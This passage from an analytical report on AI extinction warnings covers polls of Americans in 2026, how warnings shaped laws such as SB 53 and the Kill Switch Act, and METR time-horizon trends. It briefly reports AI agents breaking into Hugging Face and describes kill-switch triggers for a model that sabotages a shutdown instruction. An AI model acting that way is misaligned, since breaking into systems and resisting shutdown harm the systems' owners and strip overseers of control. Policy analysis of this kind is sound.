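For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. They point out that executives dominate policy debates in many industries and usually play down risks, as tobacco companies did. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were historically inaccurate, which suggests that companies still worry about present embarrassments. The same year, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophes. They conclude that the argument that talk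 of extinction is a distraction is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper makes a convincing case that the second premise doesn't follow automatically, since people can worry about two things at once. Its evidence about politicians is weaker, because the fact that one governor dealt with deepfakes doesn't show what he would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

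Public opinion in 2026 is also evidence against the idea that warnings about extinction distract people from other AI risks. In October, after weeks of headlines about extinction, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked which consequences of AI were a "high risk". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% gave that rating to AI hacking into secure computers, 65% to job losses, 62% to people losing the ability to decide things without AI, and 54% to greater inequality, but only 33% to human extinction.

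Institutions may behave differently, because they have fixed budgets and a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. Suppose a regulator moves two of its ten investigators from present harms to catastrophic risks. Eight remain on present harms, but if the alarm also leads to three new posts for that work, there are eleven. Surveys of the public can't show which of these outcomes is more common.

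### What the polls asked

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival in the autumn of 2026, and the answers depended heavily on the question.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least "moderate" |
| David Shor, autumn | Likelihood that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival" | 64% very or somewhat likely |
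| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |

Public First, a London firm that shares its name with the American election group, questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the "moderate" answers, the total falls from 63% to 37%, close to the 33% who told ABC's pollster that the risk was high. Most of the gap between 63% and 33% therefore probably comes from which answers each pollster counted.

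"Moderate" also has no agreed meaning. The college graduates in the forecasting study described earlier, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, might well call that a moderate risk because everyone would die. Someone can also be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival while thinking it very unlikely. The polls show that many people take the idea seriously, but they don't measure how likely the public thinks extinction is.

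Wording affects answers about policy too. Politico asked Americans whether AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether work should continue because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. They chose the pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Some people who chose the pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

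Politico later asked the same questions abroad. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the results, says that more than half of adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany saw at least a moderate risk. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. The similar figures suggest that the fear extends beyond American politics, although the shared wording could have skewed answers the same way in every country.

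### Who pays for the poll

Campaign groups commission polls as well as newspapers. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults just before the institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence. It gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, which comes from the usual formula for a sample of that size:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.022

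This covers only the luck of who ended up in the sample. It says nothing about whether the questions led people towards an answer.

A sponsor can also influence results even when every question is fair. If it asks ten questions about regulation and publicises only the three that show the most support, the overall picture may be misleading even if each figure is accurate. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, put a conclusion in the title of its 2026 survey, the *AI Safety Majority Report*. Readers need the full list of questions to judge whether to trust a figure from a campaign group or an industry group.

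Sponsors don't explain all of the support for regulation, though. Quinnipiac University, which has no campaign to run, found that 86% of its respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

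### How much voters care

It is easy to agree with a pollster, who chooses the subject, supplies the possible answers and seldom asks what the respondent would give up. Salience, the weight voters give an issue relative to others, is a better guide than such agreement to whether fear of AI will affect an election.

The salience of AI rose as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year, yet AI still came 22nd of 39 issues in Shor's ranking, roughly level with crime. A fast rise can still leave an issue far down the list. For example, if an issue went from 2% to 3% of voters' attention over a year, one more point in a week would match that year's rise but bring it only to 4%.

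Nearly three-quarters of voters in the Quinnipiac poll also said they were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But a voter who prefers guardrails may still choose the other candidate because of other issues, such as taxes or abortion.

The NBC and CNN exit polls in November don't show how many voters would have chosen AI as the country's most important issue. In NBC's poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, as NDTV Profit reported. But NBC offered only six choices when it asked for the most important issue, and AI was not among them. The economy got 39% and the state of democracy 33%, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). CNN's list also left out AI, as Scripps News' *Inside the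 coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* shows.

More than half of voters in an exit poll called data centres a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But voters could give more than one major factor, and about nine in ten said government corruption was one. About as many said the same of the cost of living.

### Did Coxon's post change public opinion?

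Much of the public's unease predated Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September. In 2023, an AI Policy Institute poll found that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, a higher share than in any of the polls of autumn 2026. By March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% held that view in May. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

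Quinnipiac's question about AI in daily life is the most useful one here because the pollster asked it both before and after the summer. At the end of September, 53% of Americans expected more harm than good, slightly fewer than in March. The Hugging Face attack, Coxon's post and the executives' calls for a slowdown all came in between, yet Americans were no more pessimistic about AI in their own lives.

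Fear of extinction may have increased. In 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov they were very concerned that AI might end the human race. In September 2026, 38% told Quinnipiac they were very concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Because "threaten" is weaker than "end", the true increase is probably smaller than 20 points.

Even a clear rise in September could not be credited to Coxon alone. Politico began its poll the day after Dario Amodei's essay, and President Trump was posting about the "hoax" while people were still answering. The summer's incidents also received their own news coverage, and they made Coxon's warning more believable.

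Data centres gave people another reason to dislike AI. In March, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). By late September the figure was nearly three-quarters. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

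Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as two separate forms of hostility to AI. They are different complaints, but they are related. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Either opinion could have caused the other.

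Americans also know AI products better than they did, and some may have disliked what they found. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

A pollster who happened to be interviewing people in the second week of September could compare those who answered on 7 September with those who answered on 10 September. This would be better than a comparison across months, because the two groups would differ little except in what the later one had heard in those three days. It would separate the effect of those days from that of the summer's incidents and most of the argument about data centres. It still couldn't separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of Evan Hubinger's reply or the news coverage of both.

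### Do repeated alarms wear out trust?

People who predict catastrophe too often may lose their audience. That had not happened with AI by the autumn of 2026, when attention to the subject was rising after more than three years of prominent extinction warnings. But this doesn't rule out fatigue among some people, or a smaller reaction than a first warning would have produced.

Many Americans already doubted the AI executives issuing the warnings. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that in Politico's poll about half thought the executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are right, nearly a quarter of Americans, and possibly many more, distrust these executives but think they are sincere about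 the danger. Holding both views is reasonable, because even a distrusted executive can be believable when admitting something that hurts their own product.

Neither poll can show whether trust is declining, because that requires asking the same people again after a predicted disaster fails to happen. Few of the best-known warnings can be tested this way yet. The deadline for Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet falls between March and September 2027, and the shortest timelines Coxon cited run to the end of that year. If those dates pass without a disaster, some people will conclude that the warnings were false and others that precautions prevented it.

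## Have the warnings changed laws and government policy?

Campaigners who warn about AI like to take credit for new laws because results please donors. Their critics often credit them too, because a law looks less respectable if panic produced it. Both sides therefore have a reason to exaggerate what the warnings achieved, and this is easy to do because almost every decision about AI after 2023 came soon after a well-known warning.

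### How to trace influence

To find out why a government acted, political scientists look for evidence of each step between the supposed cause and the decision, a method they call process tracing. Four questions cover most of what matters for a warning:

1. Did the warning come before the decision?
2. Did the officials who made the decision cite it?
3. Does the measure match what the people giving the warning asked for?
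4. Would the government have done the same thing anyway?

A warning can't have caused a decision made before it, but the fact that a warning came first proves very little. It is better evidence if politicians cited the warning, although they also cite whatever supports a decision they have already made. A match between a measure and what campaigners proposed is most convincing when it involves something unusual, such as a particular number or legal device. It is hardest to judge whether the measure would have happened without the warning, and the best evidence usually comes from earlier drafts, other governments, and similar warnings that led to nothing. A warning might also explain the timing of a bill but not its contents.

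### 2023: a sentence, a summit and an order

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, treats her speech as a sign that the idea was already shaping policy.

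The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, so the warnings of 2023 can't explain why the European Union has an AI law. That draft mostly concerned uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The final version, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, also requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. European governments had started discussing rules for general-purpose systems in 2022, so ChatGPT's success and the warnings of 2023 probably strengthened these rules without creating them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the people giving the warnings, did get a say in the details. In 2024 the Commission appointed him to chair one of the groups working on the code of practice for these developers.

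The warnings had a clearer effect in Britain. In April 2023 the government put £100 million into a taskforce meant mainly to help the country build and use AI models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in late May, a few days before all three signed the extinction statement, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. His government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written an essay that spring about slowing the race to "God-like AI", to lead the taskforce. In October Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech announcing an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce and would test new models. The taskforce's work would probably not have shifted to testing so quickly without the warnings.

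But the government did much less than the most worried people wanted. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, and the institute had no power to block a model. Sunak had said in his October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate.

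President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was stricter. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, or fragment of text, that the model learns from. A model with a trillion parameters that learned from 17 trillion tokens would therefore just pass the threshold:

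6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶

No known model was that large at the time, so the rule, like the warnings, was aimed at future systems. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published in July by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, had used the same number as an example. Politico later reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped draft the reporting rules and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. This is good evidence that specialists whose donors were worried about AI risk influenced the order's content. There is less evidence that the extinction statement influenced it. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had also been alarmed by fake pictures of himself and by a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Much of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs.

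President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept its staff and went on testing models, and the European law stayed in force. Biden's reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months because a new president could repeal it with his signature alone.

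Bareis and colleagues also argue that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central to American policy. Personal ties are weaker evidence than a record of how decisions were made, and the events of 2025 point the other way. Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of the warnings, and the administration he supported repealed the main federal measure the warnings had influenced.

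### California and New York

California's SB 1047 came closer than any earlier American bill to what campaigners wanted. The Center for AI Safety helped draft it, according to Bareis and colleagues. It would have required safety plans, outside audits and shutdown controls from developers, and let the state sue over disasters such as mass deaths from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Bareis and colleagues complain that the bill was about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". That is a fair description, but the disasters the bill listed were much more specific than human extinction.

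Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and he asked a group of experts to propose rules better supported by evidence. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's leaders. In a June 2025 report, the group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Citing developers' own tests, it also noted that evidence that AI could help with biological and other weapons had grown since the veto.

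Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Campaigners had brought the issue to his attention, but a panel that included one of their opponents had more influence on the law's content, which follows much of the panel's advice. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It omits the compulsory audits and shutdown controls in SB 1047.

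New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. Alex Bores and his co-sponsor in the state senate argued that it mostly made the companies' existing promises legally binding. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. From January 2027, developers will have to publish their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours.

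### What the dates show about 2026

The order of events greatly weakens the widespread claim that Jacob Coxon's resignation finally made Congress take AI seriously. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that the resignation had brought three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same bill, which "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills" had failed to do.

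| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| 24 August | News that a congressman wants the FRONTIER Act to cover containment |
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce a ban on superintelligence |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Two House members announce the Stop Rogue AI Act |
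| 10 September | News that a bipartisan Senate bill is gaining momentum |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil the text of their ban |

Coxon's warning, the most famous one, can't have caused the proposal to ban superintelligence, because Sanders had announced the ban five days earlier, as Walker reported at the time in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders opened his announcement with messages that OpenAI's agents had exchanged on a shared board, then quoted the July letter from AI company employees and a remark by Dario Amodei (NDTV, *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail*, 2026). His office gave incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the reason for the bill (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). So incidents and earlier warnings both influenced the proposal.

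Coxon's post could still have affected the text that appeared on 23 September. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By the 23rd, their press release, republished by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. If anything, the definition had become narrower. The sponsors had also gained public support from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Coxon may have made it easier for those employees to give it.

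The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct a federal standards agency to write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Its sponsors announced it the day after Coxon's post, but they cited the Hugging Face attack, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The timing alone is therefore not good evidence that the post prompted the bill.

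The Senate bill is the measure Coxon most plausibly influenced. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported less than two days after his post that senators from both parties might introduce it the following week. But WLRN describes a bill from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, apparently the same one, as "revived", and Thune and Klobuchar had introduced an AI bill together in 2023. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose push for a vote is covered in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), had also been proposing AI rules together since 2023. Coxon brought attention to all of these efforts. Cruz said on television that he had read the whole thread, and the Democrat Ted Lieu called it "exhibit number 739" for a bill he had introduced in July, according to *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI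 Could Cause Extinction* (International Business Times, 2026).

### The bills of July

Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would apply to systems that bring in at least $500 million a year and cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Developers would need to be able to cut off users, reduce a model's computing power, disable individual abilities or shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps if, for example, a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or its unintended behaviour caused 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

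The sponsors were open about their reason for the bill. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) calls it a direct response to such incidents, though Lieu also mentioned the abilities of Anthropic's newest models. Two days is very little time to write such detailed rules, so the sponsors probably started before the attack became public. If so, the attack explains the bill's timing better than its content. Several AI safety groups, including ControlAI, supported the bill, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident*.

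In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer objects that OpenAI's system did what it had been told to do, so its behavior doesn't show that the government needs a kill switch. He expects companies to meet only the legal minimum. The sponsors could answer that a minimum is better than nothing, but a more basic weakness is that a switch can't help until someone notices a problem.

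Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could restrict a company's work if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The sponsors had published a discussion draft before the attack, so the attack can't explain the bill's main design. A central idea of the bill is that the government should license competing private organisations to check the developers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, says in its press release that it developed and championed this model. Fathom has an interest in taking the credit, but the bill closely matches its proposal.

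Obernolte talked mainly about clear national rules and American leadership (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The attack changed what people wanted to add to the bill. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

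### What the White House agreed to

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The order came before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's post, so neither can have caused it.

On 22 September Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He also announced that federal documents would replace "artificial" with "super", which he thought sounded better. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* infers from his remarks that he didn't know "superintelligence" already had a meaning.

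A week later Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but the accord is voluntary, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains. It is much closer to Amodei's proposal to let outside evaluators into the companies than to a slowdown. The companies' own leaders had asked for more oversight in the month before the accord, and Trump's aides had been worrying about cyberattacks for longer. The extinction warnings may have made him want to be seen doing something, but nothing in his public statements suggests that he accepted them.

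The channel with China is just as hard to attribute to the warnings. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a line of communication for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios and Reuters. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, so some contact might have resumed without the summer's events. A channel for incidents also fits the worry about rogue agents better than the worry about extinction. Two weeks later Senator Maria Cantwell was still asking for a secure line like the Cold War's "red phone", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

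### Congress after the election

Senators left for the election campaign without advancing any broad AI package. The Democrats then won both chambers, with 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite an exit poll in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* and say that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. But the same kind of poll found even more voters worried about corruption and the cost of living, so "mandate" is too strong.

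The new majority has produced tougher bills. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would leave states free to enforce laws at least as protective as the Act (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). In July its sponsors had presented uniform national rules as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The balance of power in Congress shifted between those dates, while the warnings changed little.

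Early in December two Democrats and a Republican released a draft SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before anyone could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that these two bills and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They also think Schiff's bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law, which is surprising because Trump calls the danger a hoax.

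None of these bills had become law by early December, and Trump could veto them next year. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto, so Democrats would have to win over about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The AI measures closest to passing had little to do with extinction. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Members of both parties also wanted to add limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill.

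### Campaigners asked for pauses and got paperwork

| | What campaigners asked for | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A six-month pause, and extinction as a global priority | A summit, testing institutes and an American reporting rule that lasted until 2025 |
| 2024–25 | Audits and shutdown controls in California, and a ban on releasing the riskiest models in New York | Published safety practices, incident reports and, in California, protection for whistleblowers |
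| 2026 | A slowdown, and a ban on superintelligence | Voluntary testing before release, a voluntary accord on audits, and talks with China |

By December 2026, no government in these cases had paused development or banned a kind of frontier system because of the warnings. This counts against the fear that talk of extinction will push governments into drastic laws. It doesn't show that the warnings failed, because a large demand can make a smaller one look moderate. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, and simply comparing the demand with the law misses it. SB 53 might have seemed extreme in 2023, but after the fight over SB 1047 it was the mild option, and Anthropic endorsed it.

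Disclosure rules can win more votes than a pause on AI development, because people who disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe can support the same rule. Most of the measures that survived would make sense even to people who think the danger is smaller.

### Extinction talk or incidents?

Bareis and colleagues argue that talk of catastrophic AI is already influencing policy decisions. A stronger claim, that extinction talk is largely responsible for the urgency of AI regulation, fits 2023 fairly well, at least in Britain. There had been no serious incident involving a frontier model, and the prime minister quoted the extinction statement. But governments were also reacting to ChatGPT, which had shown millions of people how fast the technology was improving.

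The claim fits less well in 2026. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the superintelligence ban all cited incidents. So did ten House members who asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov. Only Sanders and Casar rested much of their case on an existential threat. Earlier insiders had also given well-known warnings when they left their companies, including Geoffrey Hinton at Google in 2023 and the safety researcher Jan Leike at OpenAI in 2024, but neither departure set off a comparable rush in Congress. Coxon also pointed to incidents, writing in the thread reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made agreements between American companies to slow down more viable.

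Cybersecurity law followed a similar course. Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012, but that year's cybersecurity bill did not pass the Senate. Congress did not require critical industries to report cyberattacks until 2022, after criminals had forced the Colonial Pipeline to shut down, leading to petrol queues on the East Coast.

But people interpreted the Hugging Face attack differently. Thierer saw a security failure by a company that had given its software a task, while Lieu saw "rogue AI models", no doubt partly because people had spent three years telling Congress to expect them. Because of the warnings, drafts, experts and campaign groups were also ready when the attack made the news. Without the attack, the FRONTIER Act would probably still exist, but it might have taken months for a sponsor to see an opening for the Kill Switch Act. Without Coxon, nearly all of the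 same bills would exist, but fewer senators would have felt they had to comment on them that week.

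## Is AI capability growing as fast as the warnings say?

Most warnings about frontier AI depend on a claim about speed. Jacob Coxon's fear that events could be out of control by the end of 2027 makes sense only if AI systems improve enormously in a very short time. Calmer experts also stress speed. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) pointed to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score had risen from about 10% to about 25% in less than a year. Outsiders can check claims about speed more easily than most other parts of the warnings, because companies release new models every few months and anyone with access can test them.

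### How METR measures a time horizon

The most famous evidence is a chart from the research institute METR. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described METR's test as many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

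METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI model six tries at every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The curve has roughly this form:

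P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR had measured a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. A logistic curve fitted to those two points, with success plotted against the log of task length, has a slope b of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

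A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and a model usually finishes them much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in two hours. The people METR times are new to each project, like freelance contractors, and someone who knew the project well might need far less time. The tasks also come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, which is true of few jobs. METR has found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, but at very different task lengths. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers driving and operating a computer, among others.

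The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that METR shares a building with several groups that worry about AI. But METR publishes its data and the code for its analysis, so a critic who suspects exaggeration can rerun it.

### How fast is the trend?

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 in the table below come from METR (2026), which re-estimated older models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026. In March, METR corrected an error that had raised the values for recent models by up to 20%. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

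| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

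METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026, the estimated doubling time depended on the starting year. If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year.

| Models counted | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
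|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | Nearly 300 times |

A one-hour horizon would grow to 13 hours after two years on the slowest of these trends, which doubles every 196 days, and to about seven working weeks on the fastest, which doubles every 89 days. A campaigner who quotes only the faster figure and a sceptic who quotes only the slower one are both citing real measurements. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. For the period since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on METR's old tasks and 131 days on its new ones.

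Epoch AI instead measures progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). No single benchmark suits both weak old models and strong new ones, so Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different exams.

GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase of about 90% in the rate. Epoch links the change to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It warns that the speed-up may be limited to programming, mathematics and other work where a computer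 can check the answer.

Epoch's index and the 80% time horizon agree fairly well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the index corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months and grow eightfold in a year.

### Did the models of 2026 break the trend?

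Claude Mythos Preview is the model people most often describe as a leap. METR tested an early version about four months after the release of Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours. In four months, that horizon would have grown to about 8 hours on the trend since 2019, 10 hours on the trend since 2023 and 14 hours on the trend since 2024. METR's figure for Mythos was at least 16 hours, well above the 2019 trend but close to the 2024 one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI, also thought Mythos was not far off trend.

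Marcus's reading is a good answer to the claim that Mythos is an unprecedented leap, but it doesn't rebut the claim that AI is improving fast. By METR's measure, a model exactly on the recent trend would be many times more capable than the best model of a year earlier, so people who look at the subject only once a year would see a leap each time.

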